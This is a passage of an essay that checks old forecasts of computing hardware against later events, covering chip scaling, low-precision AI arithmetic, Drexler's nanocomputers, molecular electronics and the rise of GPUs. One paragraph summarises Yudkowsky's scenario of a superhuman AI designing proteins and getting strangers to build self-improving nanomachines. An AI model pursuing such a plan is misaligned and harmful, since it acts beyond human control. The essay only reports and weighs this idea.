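Lithography projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer details. Bostrom thought phase-shift masks, which sharpen a pattern by making light waves cancel at its edges, might bring the narrowest lines down to 130 nanometres. He expected manufacturers to need another method, such as extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, for narrower lines.

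Chipmakers got well below 130 nanometres with ordinary ultraviolet light by putting water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, and by printing the densest patterns in several passes. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, against 193 for the light it replaced, and can print in one pass what had taken several. It reached volume production around 2019, about two decades after Bostrom listed it. Circuits kept shrinking in the meantime because the older method could be improved much further than he supposed.

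The names of manufacturing processes make transistors sound smaller than they are. Ho and colleagues note that neighbouring gates on a "3 nm" process are about 48 nanometres apart. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, which works out at one transistor for every square of 100 by 100 nanometres.

Changing the shape of the transistor eliminated much of the leakage. In the older flat design, the gate controls the channel only from above, so current can leak underneath. In a FinFET, which Intel brought into mass production in the early 2010s, the channel is a raised fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. Ho and colleagues calculate that a chip with as many transistors as the H100 would waste 520 watts while idle if it had the leakage typical of older transistors. That is about three-quarters of the H100's maximum power. With FinFETs, the chip would waste about a hundredth of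 a watt. In the newest designs, the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. Samsung introduced such transistors in 2022 and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, in 2025.

These shapes haven't brought back Dennard scaling. Supply voltages are still around 0.7 volts, and one analysis that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 needed to keep leakage acceptably low and 0.3 to deliver enough current.

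Stacking circuits in layers fits more of them into a small space without shrinking them. It has gone furthest in memory, including the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside AI accelerators. Stacking processors is harder because heat cannot easily escape from the middle layers.

The cells of SRAM, the fast memory on the processor that holds data close to the arithmetic circuits, have almost stopped shrinking, which has become a problem. In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a forecaster reviewing earlier hardware predictions judged them fairly solid but regretted not having foreseen how critical this "SRAM wall" would be.

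### Arithmetic with fewer bits

AI chips have improved faster than their transistors have shrunk, partly because they now work with less precise numbers. A simple multiplier circuit multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, so its size grows with the square of the number of bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors and a 16-bit one about 4,800. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors well, so designers can replace one precise multiplier with several less precise ones. Shorter numbers also use less memory and take less time to move.

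The other reason is specialisation. In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction, which saves much of the work of fetching instructions and data for each calculation. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) attributes the gains at low precision to both this kind of design and the shorter numbers. The H100, for example, does 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores about 15 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. By the rule of squares, halving the number of bits should make it only about four times as fast.

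Epoch AI has also compiled the peak speeds of individual chips. For Nvidia's main data-centre accelerators, in trillions of operations per second, they are:

| Chip | Year | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 11 | 21 | – |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 120 | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 19 | 310 | 620 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 2,000 |
| B200 | 2024 | 62 | 2,200 | 4,500 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 | 160 |

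(The 16-bit figures from the V100 onwards are for tensor cores.)

Between 2016 and 2025, ordinary 32-bit speed rose about sevenfold and 16-bit speed about 120-fold. If the 32-bit gain measures what smaller transistors and bigger chips contributed, tensor cores and shorter numbers contributed the remaining factor of about 16. This division is rough because Nvidia could have devoted more of each chip to 32-bit circuits. The last column shows how much such design choices matter. Blackwell Ultra is far slower than the B200 at 8-bit integer arithmetic, although its transistors are no worse.

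Even the sevenfold gain comes partly from larger chips. The H100 is already close to the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one piece, so Nvidia built the B200 by joining two large pieces of silicon. The extra silicon accounts for most of the B200's advantage over the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI finds that, across accelerators from many companies, tensor cores and AI number formats give 6 to 13 times the speed of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, depending on the format. It attributes about half of the overall improvement since their introduction to them. Speed in 32-bit arithmetic has doubled every 2.3 years, so a thirteenfold gain equals about eight and a half years of progress at that rate.

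Shorter numbers can't keep providing gains like this. The Next Platform reported that until 2022, developers generally trained AI systems with 16 or more bits and used 8-bit integers only to run them. Nvidia and Intel then released chips with an 8-bit floating-point format that they said could also handle some training. Some newer chips also offer 4-bit arithmetic. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings. Only two more are possible before reaching a single bit, and accuracy is likely to suffer well before that.

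For now, better design is raising performance more than smaller circuits are. Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, which began shipping in August 2026, moved from a 4 nm to a 3 nm process. The new process fits roughly 1.4 times as many transistors into the same area, but Nvidia had announced a 3.3-fold gain in 8-bit floating-point speed over the previous generation for a rack with the same number of chips.

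### How much room is left

The industry's plans suggest that shrinking will continue slowly. The 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, a forecast by industry engineers, predicted that the main dimensions would stop shrinking around 2028 and that the distance between gates would fall only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If everything else on the chip shrank in proportion, that would make room for 1.6 times as many transistors in fifteen years. TSMC said in April 2025 that its A14 process would enter production in 2028 with a little over 20 per cent more logic density than the 2 nm process it was then about to introduce. If density doubled every two years, it would rise by that much in about six months.

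Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022, estimated when progress in GPUs would stop. It found that two variables, transistor size and the number of processing cores, explained nearly all the performance gains among 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It then projected both forward until transistors could shrink no further, at somewhere between 0.7 and about 3 nanometres, and designers could no longer build cores from fewer transistors. The median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. Performance would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

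Chips have already entered that range. AMD's MI300X reached 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2023, according to Epoch AI, while Nvidia's data-centre chips have mostly stayed just below 10¹⁴. The projection left out tensor cores, so it covered a kind of performance that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, no longer tries hard to increase. It also left out stacked processors and used the names of manufacturing processes to estimate transistor size. Those names had tracked transistor size in the past, but the data included few FinFET chips. The projected dates are probably a better guide to when shrinking will end than to when AI chips will stop improving.

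Energy may be the firmer limit. Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy a conventional chip could use per 4-bit operation by adding the energy needed to switch its transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. They assumed that each operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and that switching one reliably takes between ten and a few hundred times the Landauer limit. For the wires, they used ranges of length, capacitance and voltage. They sampled repeatedly from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule at 16 bits, so the estimate leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

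The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the room for improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The central estimate may also be optimistic, since it allows for voltages as low as 0.1 volts. Others consider 0.5 volts the practical minimum. Charging a wire at that voltage would take 25 times as much energy, because the energy is proportional to the square of the voltage.

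At the rate reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the remaining 207-fold improvement would take about 16 years from the H100's release, until 2038. Computing could still get cheaper after that if chips did. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. But once electricity became the main expense, a fixed budget would buy more computation only if power got cheaper.

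## What was molecular nanotechnology expected to deliver, and what happened?

Even at its estimated physical limit, a conventional chip would do only about 200 times as much computation per joule as an H100. In the 1980s the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a computer that would do several thousand times as much, with moving parts about a nanometre wide in place of transistors. He wanted to build it using molecular nanotechnology, in which the designer chooses the position of every atom.

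Drexler first argued for molecular nanotechnology in 1981. He expected chemists to learn to design proteins that would serve as parts for molecular machines. These machines would hold reactive molecules in exact positions while they bonded, and so build things that ordinary chemistry can't. He listed computing devices among the main benefits. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined tiny mobile "assemblers" that could bond atoms into almost any stable pattern.

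Drexler made the technical case in *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), a doctoral thesis supervised by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and then in the textbook *Nanosystems* (1992). The textbook proposes a factory that would make a limited range of stiff, diamond-like products, a narrower goal than the assemblers. Drexler planned backwards from this factory, asking at each stage what simpler machine could build the one he had just described. The first machines would be made of molecules that assemble themselves in solution. Later ones would work in a sealed, inert space, where they could handle the reactive molecules needed to make diamond-like parts.

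The factory would also have made computers cheap. According to a brief investigation by Open Philanthropy, Drexler claimed that a factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) and double its own capital stock in the same time. At that rate, one kilogram of machinery would become a thousand tonnes after about twenty doublings, or a little over two days.

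### A computer made of sliding rods

*Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, describes Drexler's design in detail and notes that Thomas Fowler built a calculator from sliding wooden rods as early as the 1840s.

Each of Drexler's rods is about a nanometre wide, carries small knobs and can rest in either of two positions, which stand for 0 and 1. Where two rods cross at right angles, a knob on the first may block a knob on the second. On each clock tick, a drive mechanism pulls on the second rod through a spring. The rod slides unless the first rod blocks it, in which case the spring stretches and the rod stays where it is. The second rod's position can then control a third, much as one transistor's output switches another.

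Suppose two input rods cross one output rod, and each input rod blocks the output rod when set to 1. The output rod can slide only if both inputs are 0. This is a NOR gate, and engineers can build any logic circuit from NOR gates alone.

The memory cell, or register, is a small chamber divided by a barrier. A ball sits on the left for 0 or on the right for 1. To erase the cell, the machine lowers the barrier so that the ball wanders freely, then pushes the ball to the left with a spring-loaded rod. The push must release at least the Landauer limit in heat. The gates don't erase anything as they slide, so they can release less heat than that, and Freitas gives their loss as 1.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per cycle.

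Drexler's reference processor has a million gates and 10,000 registers in a cube 400 nanometres across. At a billion cycles per second, the gates would use about 13 nanowatts, and erasing every register once per cycle would use about 30 more. Freitas puts the whole processor at roughly 60 nanowatts and a billion operations per second, ten times the speed of a typical desktop computer in 1998. That is 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule, which is consistent with Drexler's rounded figure of 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt.

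Mechanical nanocomputers would have an advantage in size and energy use, but not in speed. Signals travel along a diamond rod at about the speed of sound, and mechanical parts must move atomic nuclei, which are thousands of times heavier than electrons. Freitas thought electronic devices of the same size might switch a thousand to ten thousand times faster. But mechanical parts are easier to model, so Drexler could calculate how they would behave without building any.

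Drexler's figures are all calculations, and heat makes them hard to get right. Heat makes the rods vibrate, and a rod that vibrates too far may slip past a knob that should have stopped it. Drexler estimated the error rates and chose rods and springs stiff enough to keep them low. If he was too optimistic, larger and slower parts would reduce the errors but lose some of the advantage over transistors.

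### Brain-scale hardware in a speck

Each reference processor would perform a billion operations per second, so 100,000 of them would match Moravec's estimate for the brain, a million would match Carlsmith's central estimate, and 100 million would match Bostrom's upper estimate. Packed without gaps, they would produce almost 10¹² watts of heat per cubic metre. Drexler believed he could cool about a tenth of that, so the processors would have to be spread through roughly ten times their own volume.

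| Operations per second | Power | Width of cube, processors only | Width of cube, with room for cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 6 milliwatts | 0.02 mm | 0.04 mm |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith) | 60 milliwatts | 0.04 mm | 0.08 mm |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom) | 6 watts | 0.19 mm | 0.39 mm |

The middle row describes a computer about as wide as a human hair. An H100 uses 700 watts to perform about the same number of 16-bit operations per second.

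Memory would take up more room than the processors in the table's first two rows. Moravec estimated that the brain's synapses store the equivalent of 100 million megabytes. At the density Freitas gives for memory made of rods, this would fill a cube 0.43 millimetres wide. The table also leaves out the connections between processors, which would matter a great deal for a brain-like program.

### The dispute over assemblers

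Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon-60 molecule, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. A chemical reaction involves several atoms around the place where the bond forms. Smalley wrote that an assembler would need many fingers to control them all, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space. The atoms would also stick to the fingers instead of coming off in the right place.

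Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. Enzymes join molecules precisely without fingers, and so do ribosomes, which build proteins in cells. In his design, a machine would hold a reactive molecule by a chemical "handle" and press it against the right spot on the workpiece.

Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Without something like an enzyme to guide the reaction, he argued, pressing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong result. Drexler answered that the machine would guide the reaction by controlling where the molecules are, since a reactive molecule can't attack a site it is never brought near.

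Drexler seems to have been right about the fingers. Smalley's second argument is stronger, because it depends on which reactions work, and calculation alone had not settled that. But building a computer requires much less than a universal assembler. If machines could reliably build diamond-like rods and housings, it wouldn't matter that they couldn't make steel or wood. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who works with atomic-scale microscopes, told Open Philanthropy that he thought molecular manufacturing would work only with a limited range of materials. That limit would rule out the assemblers described in *Engines of Creation*, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent machines from building the computer.

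Some experiments support Drexler on the basic step. In 1989 IBM researchers spelled "IBM" by dragging xenon atoms across a surface with a scanning tunnelling microscope. In 2003 a group in Osaka used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back, by mechanical force alone.

Neither group built a three-dimensional machine part, and their methods were very slow. Drexler's processor would weigh about 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms, so if it were all carbon it would contain about five billion atoms. Someone who placed one atom a minute would take about 9,500 years to build it, while a device working at Drexler's rate of a million operations per second would take about an hour and a half.

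### Was the idea refuted, or never pursued?

Nobody has built a mechanical nanocomputer. The nearest thing is probably a set of logic circuits that IBM made in 2002 from carbon monoxide molecules on a copper surface. Each molecule knocked the next one over, like a row of dominoes. The circuits took hours to set up and worked only once.

Official reviews did not settle whether Drexler's machines are possible. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society reported finding no evidence for them in the peer-reviewed literature. But it gave the subject only a couple of pages and, as Open Philanthropy points out, seems to have been discussing the assemblers in Drexler's first book more than the factories in his second. The US National Academy of Sciences looked more closely in 2006. It identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but said nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or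 efficiency of such systems. It recommended funding experiments to find out.

Very little money went to such experiments. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that molecular nanotechnology had "begun to pick up steam" and was attracting more funding. Funding for nanotechnology was growing, but most of it paid for other work, such as new materials, coatings and small electronic devices. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative had a budget of more than $1.5 billion in 2015, yet Open Philanthropy found no focused effort to develop atomically precise manufacturing, Drexler's later name for his proposal. Drexler said in a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2015) that "nanotechnology" now often refers to substantially unrelated fields.

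Drexler blames the lack of progress on researchers not agreeing about whether the technology is feasible and how to reach it. He and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, thought that a version powerful enough to change society might take only a decade if researchers agreed on a path and had enough money. But the physicist Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that progress has been slow mainly because the science is hard, and that much ordinary research in nanoscience already tests Drexler's proposals. He particularly doubted that soft machines made of biological molecules could build hard, diamond-like ones, a step that Drexler's preferred route depends on.

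At least one project attempted molecular nanotechnology directly. In 2008 a British research council gave Moriarty about £1.5 million to test whether a microscope tip could build diamond structures atom by atom. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth by pushing on them, but did not build diamond parts.

On this evidence, the proposal is untested rather than refuted, but I don't think neglect is the only reason. Bostrom estimated in the 1990s that companies were spending $20 billion to $30 billion a year on microchip research, and they had every reason to pay for a better way of making computers. Each improvement in silicon gave them a product to sell, and the sales paid for the next improvement. Drexler's plan required years of work on crude molecular machines before any of them could compete with a chip. He showed, at most, that the technology might be possible.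 As Bostrom remarked of such studies generally, they cannot be used to predict when anyone will build it.

### Switches made of single molecules

Molecular electronics is a different idea that often goes by the same name. It keeps the electric currents of an ordinary chip but replaces the transistors with molecules that act as switches. It doesn't require an assembler, because chemists can make trillions of identical molecules in a flask. Moravec reported in 1998 that researchers had already demonstrated such switches. He thought they might eventually allow a billion times as much circuitry in a given volume.

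Chemical assembly produces defects and can't easily put each component in a chosen place. Researchers at Hewlett-Packard (HP) and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) found a possible answer in Teramac, an experimental computer that HP had built from cheap, faulty parts. *A Defect-Tolerant Computer Architecture* (Heath, Kuekes and colleagues, 1998) reported that Teramac ran some tasks 100 times as fast as a high-end workstation, even though it contained about 220,000 defects, any one of which could have stopped a conventional computer.

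Teramac had far more wires and switches than any one program needed. Software tested them and recorded which were broken, then laid out each program's circuits on the parts that worked. About 3 per cent of the machine's 7.7 million components were defective, according to Tech Monitor, and HP believed the machine could have worked with 50 per cent defective. Its clock ran at only 1 megahertz, so it got its speed by doing many operations at once.

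This suggested a new way to build computers. A factory could make a simple, repetitive structure chemically, accept its faults, and add the complexity afterwards. In *Defect Tolerant Molecular Electronics*, Philip Kuekes, Teramac's architect at HP, describes this last step as downloading the design into the hardware electrically. HP and UCLA worked with researchers at Berkeley to try the approach with molecular memory and logic, according to a conference abstract published by AVS, a materials and surface science society.

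They chose a crossbar, two layers of parallel wires laid at right angles to each other with switchable molecules between them. A thousand wires in each direction make a million crossings, and each crossing can store a bit. Snider, Kuekes and colleagues (2005), in *Nanoelectronic architectures*, called crossbars the easiest computing structures to make at this scale and simulated how well circuits built from them would tolerate defects. HP had made a 64-bit crossbar memory in 2002. In 2007 Heath, by then at Caltech, and his collaborators made one with 160,000 bits in an area about the size of a white blood cell. Many of the bits didn't work, and software had to find the good ones, as in Teramac.

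In 2001 Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, announced transistors made from a single layer of molecules and even from individual molecules. *Science* named molecular circuits its breakthrough of the year, partly because of his results. Other laboratories could not repeat them, and in 2002 an investigating committee found that he had fabricated or manipulated data in at least 16 cases. Bell Labs dismissed him, and the journals retracted his papers.

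The fraud did not discredit the independent work at HP and UCLA. A finding by HP's own researchers probably did more damage. In 2004 they reported that some of their junctions switched in the same way whatever molecules they contained, which suggested that the metal electrodes caused the switching. HP later moved to titanium dioxide switches. Crossbars reached the market in Intel's Optane memory, but without molecular switches, and Intel gave up on Optane in 2022.

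Electronic nanoprocessors did not get much further. Das, Picconatto and colleagues (2006), in *System-Level Design and Simulation of Nanomemories and Nanoprocessors*, were still working with designs and simulations. In 2011 a group from Harvard and the research organisation MITRE built a programmable circuit from nanowires. A contributor to Foresight Institute's *more on first programmable nanoprocessor* hailed it as the first nanocomputer and proof that nanocomputers would be electronic. The circuit had 496 working transistors in about 960 square micrometres. An H100 has more than 90,000 transistors in the same area.

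### Nanotubes and atom-thin sheets

Materials from nanotechnology research have done better as replacements for the silicon in ordinary transistors. A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder about a nanometre across, and molybdenum disulphide forms sheets three atoms thick. A gate can control such a thin channel very well, so transistors made from these materials should leak less current than silicon ones at very small sizes.

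| Year | Built at | Material | Transistors | Type of processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Stanford | Carbon nanotubes | 178 | 1-bit |
| 2017 | Vienna | Molybdenum disulphide | 115 | 1-bit |
| 2019 | MIT | Carbon nanotubes | More than 14,000 | 16-bit |
| 2024 | Peking University | Carbon nanotubes | 3,000 | 2-bit arithmetic for AI |
| 2025 | Fudan University | Molybdenum disulphide | 5,900 | 32-bit |
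| 2025 | Penn State | Molybdenum disulphide and tungsten diselenide | More than 2,000 | One-instruction computer |

The 2025 machines are real computers but very slow, with clocks running at kilohertz rather than gigahertz. Even the largest processor in the table, MIT's, has about half as many transistors as Intel's 8086 of 1978, which had 29,000.

Defects are again the main obstacle. Some nanotubes conduct all the time, and a transistor that contains one may never switch off. Engineers had thought that a large processor would need tubes of 99.999999 per cent purity. The MIT group found that some combinations of logic gates tolerate the bad tubes better than others. By using only those combinations, it could build with tubes of 99.99 per cent purity, which suppliers could already provide.

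None of these processors needs molecular manufacturing. The engineers grow or deposit the material on a wafer and pattern it with lithography, so if the new transistors succeed, they will extend the route silicon has followed.

### Nanotechnology designed by AI

Neither Moravec nor Bostrom needed nanotechnology for his forecast, and AI has since advanced a long way without it. Some writers have suggested that advanced AI will come first and then design the nanotechnology. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2008 how this might happen. An AI much more capable than human scientists would work out how to design proteins that act as machine parts, order the matching DNA from commercial laboratories by email, and have someone mix the products. This would produce crude machines, which would then build better ones.

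This is close to the path Drexler laid out in 1981, and AI has since made progress on its first step. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. Researchers now use AI to design proteins that don't exist in nature. If Drexler is right that progress has stalled because there is no convincing plan, an AI that could check thousands of designs might produce one.

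If Jones is right, that would help less. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had determined over several decades. There is no comparable record of reactions for building diamond-like parts, because hardly anyone has tried them. An AI could simulate many of these reactions, but somebody would still have to run experiments to learn which simulations to trust.

The first advanced AI systems can be built without Drexler's computer, which would matter more for how many could run afterwards. He thought a cubic centimetre of his processors could perform 10²¹ instructions per second on about 100 kilowatts, enough for a million systems that each need 10¹⁵. A million H100s would draw about 700 megawatts.

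## Why did parallel machines fail AI in the 1990s and carry it later?

Parallel computing requires only more processors of a familiar kind and software that divides the work among them, whereas Drexler's computer would have required a new way of making things. Bostrom thought parallel computing would suit AI because the brain also does many things at once. Yet AI researchers got little out of parallel machines in the 1990s. Since about 2012, they have trained nearly all the leading AI systems on highly parallel chips, most of which descend from video game hardware.

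### Why a thousand processors are rarely a thousand times faster

Some parts of a job have to happen in order. Suppose a program takes 20 minutes on one processor, and 19 of those minutes are work that any number of processors could share. With 4,096 processors, the shared work takes about a quarter of a second, but the rest still takes a minute because its steps have to happen in order. The program runs about 20 times faster, and adding more processors would hardly help.

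This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. If *n* processors can share a fraction *p* of the work, the program runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

A program can get even half the ideal speed-up from 4,096 processors only if less than about 0.024 per cent of its work can't be divided among them.

The law limits parallel machines less than it seems to, because people with bigger computers usually run bigger jobs, as the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988. If the shared work in the example grows to 19,000 minutes while the rest still takes one minute, 4,096 processors finish about 3,400 times faster than one would.

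Processors also spend time exchanging data. Suppose a job involves 100 seconds of work that can be split evenly, but each processor adds a hundredth of a second of communication to the running time. With 100 processors, the job takes two seconds, half of it communication. With 1,000, it takes just over ten seconds, nearly all of it communication.

### The Connection Machine

Hanson suggested in 1998 that AI researchers had used Connection Machines before 1990, and Moravec replied from his own experience. Thinking Machines had designed these computers with AI in mind. One model, the CM-2, was a grid of tiny processors that each handled one bit at a time. A few AI laboratories received versions with 4,096 processors.

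Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992, trying to run his robot's mapping program on a CM-2. The program combined sensor readings into a map of the robot's surroundings. It kept two grids of data and repeatedly had to line them up in different ways, which meant moving a lot of data between processors. He tried about half a dozen arrangements and never got more than about 40 MIPS, or 10,000 instructions per second from each processor. The workstation on his desk managed 20 MIPS, so two workstations would have matched the CM-2 for much less money and trouble.

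The CM-2 was very good at some other tasks, such as physical simulations in which each point depends mainly on its neighbours. Moravec thought its successor, the CM-5, would have been more useful to him because it connected ordinary workstation processors through a more flexible network. But even the smallest CM-5 cost a few million dollars. Instead, he sometimes ran learning programs on a few dozen workstations over the holidays. He couldn't routinely control a robot that way because the workstations' users complained when their machines slowed down.

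Moravec had seen the same thing happen to other specialized machines for robot vision. Their hardware and software took about five years to become usable, and by then general-purpose computers were just as powerful and cost less.

Moravec estimated that a general-purpose machine may need ten or more times the resources of one built for a single task. If the computing speed a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, it rises tenfold in five years, which cancels a tenfold advantage by the time the special machine becomes usable. The catch-up rule therefore fails if special hardware is ready sooner, ordinary computers improve more slowly, or the initial advantage is much larger, and all three happened with GPUs.

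### Clemmensen's objection

In the peer comments, Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, suggested a way around the rule. Deep Blue had combined general-purpose processors with special chips that evaluated chess positions. Clemmensen proposed using reprogrammable logic chips, whose circuits the owner can rearrange with software. He guessed that a $20 chip could hold one chess evaluator and that Deep Blue had 256 evaluators. Less than $6,000 of extra parts would give a high-end desktop computer Deep Blue's ability, and the owner could later reprogram the chips for other tasks. Manufacturers already used such chips in many commercial products, so he expected the chips to improve about as quickly as ordinary processors.

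Moravec agreed and gave graphics hardware as another example, but he thought the advantage might be "fleeting". Motorola was leaving the hardware modem business because ordinary processors could now do the same work in software. Clemmensen replied that engineers kept finding harder jobs for special hardware, such as faster network connections.

Clemmensen chose reprogrammable logic, which has remained difficult to program and never became the main hardware for AI. But he was right to look for specialized hardware with a large market outside AI.

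### Other parallel bets

Japan's Fifth Generation project, launched in 1982, built parallel computers for logical reasoning and measured their speed in logical inferences per second. The project produced working machines, but ordinary computers overtook them. Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, wrote in the peer comments that not much had come of the project.

Several companies and universities made chips for neural networks around 1990. One from Bell Labs could read about a thousand handwritten characters per second. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) explains that these chips were short-lived because each new version required expensive custom silicon and there was no consumer market to pay for it.

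Evolvable hardware, which Bostrom hoped would allow much larger chips, did no better. Hugo de Garis, a researcher in Kyoto, designed a "brain machine" in which simulated neural circuits would evolve on reprogrammable chips. He wanted it to control a robot kitten. His collaborators delivered hardware around 2000, but they never got the kitten's brain working, and the Belgian laboratory where he was working by then went bankrupt in 2001.

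Volunteer computing over the internet worked well for other sciences. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of alien life, attracted millions of volunteers after its launch in 1999. Each volunteer's computer could analyse a separate piece of data without communicating with the others. Bostrom thought brain simulations might also be easy to divide this way, but the parts of a neural network have to exchange data constantly. For a network with 100 million adjustable numbers, a 1999 home modem would have taken about 16 hours to send one full set of changes.

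IBM's Blue Gene was a successful supercomputer, but it had little influence on AI. Scientists used it mainly for simulations, including one of a small piece of brain tissue. It also missed its original target. In 2000 Bostrom reported that it would exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second by about 2005, but by October 2005 it had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴.

### Why graphics chips broke the rule

A graphics processing unit (GPU) draws a picture by running the same short program on many pixels at once. Video game players bought millions of GPUs, and those sales paid for frequent new designs. AI researchers could buy these GPUs for a few hundred dollars each, without funding their development.

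At first, researchers using GPUs had to write their calculations as graphics operations. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a version of C, a common programming language. The same program could usually run on the next GPU too, so researchers no longer had to wait years for usable software each time the hardware changed.

Neural networks also suit GPUs unusually well, because most of their work is matrix multiplication. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs that processes 1,000 examples together performs a billion multiplications, but only three million numbers have to move in or out. The chip can calculate the million sums independently and use each input and each weight a thousand times. This largely avoids both Amdahl's problem and the communication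 delays that spoiled Moravec's program.

Meanwhile, ordinary processors had stopped getting much faster at doing one thing at a time because Dennard scaling had ended. Their makers were also adding cores, so programmers had to divide up their work even on ordinary processors.

In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported that a GPU could train large neural networks up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core processor. A network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks. For a different learning method, their GPU program was only 5 to 15 times as fast as earlier methods.

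In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two gaming GPUs to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network with 60 million weights, in five to six days. They didn't report how long an ordinary processor would have taken, but at Raina's highest ratio, a single dual-core processor would have needed about two years. In a contest to identify the objects in photographs, AlexNet's top five guesses missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

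Researchers could also have used many ordinary processors. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. Hooker compares this with a system built a year later that did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs, but according to the paper on the later system, it used three machines. That was still far cheaper than the thousand machines Google had used.

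Google then designed a chip specifically for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). It had considered special hardware since 2006, but its data centres had enough spare capacity to run the few suitable programs almost for free. In 2013 it calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double in size. Google designed, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months, far less than Moravec's five years.

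The TPU's main component is a grid of 65,536 small multipliers that pass numbers directly from one to the next, which saves many trips to memory. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) found that the TPU ran trained networks about 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPUs and ordinary processors in the same data centres, and did about 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. Some of this gain came from using 8-bit numbers. The first TPU couldn't train networks, so Google kept buying GPUs for that. Even if ordinary processors had doubled in speed every two years, they would have needed eight to ten years to catch up.

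### Do the available chips decide which ideas win?

In what Hooker calls a "hardware lottery," an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even though another idea may be better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out backpropagation, the standard training method, by the 1980s and had used it to train image-recognition networks by 1989. The wider field accepted neural networks only about two decades later, when GPUs made larger ones practical.

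She also worries about capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, so researchers may give up on an idea like this without learning how good it could be.

Hooker's history makes the early hardware look slightly worse than it was. She lists a 1989 machine called the Ring Array Processor among those designed for logic programming, but its builders in Berkeley used it to train neural networks for speech recognition. Early neural-network researchers also lacked the large collections of examples that AlexNet learned from, so hardware can't fully explain the delay.

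As Hooker admits, it's hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. The best test so far concerns language models. Before 2017 the leading ones were recurrent networks, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which read a passage one word at a time and update an internal state after each, so a GPU can't process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can process all the words in a passage at once during training. This makes it a much better fit for GPUs, but it might also be a better design even apart from the hardware.

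Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small transformers and LSTMs and counting operations instead of time, which removes the transformer's advantage of keeping more of the GPU busy. The LSTM still needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as many to reach a higher one. They estimate by extrapolation that the difference would be 77-fold at the amounts of computation typical of 2017. So the transformer seems to have been better than the LSTMs of its time even apart from its fuller use of the GPU, although these experiments used networks with at most 29 million weights and a plain one-layer LSTM.

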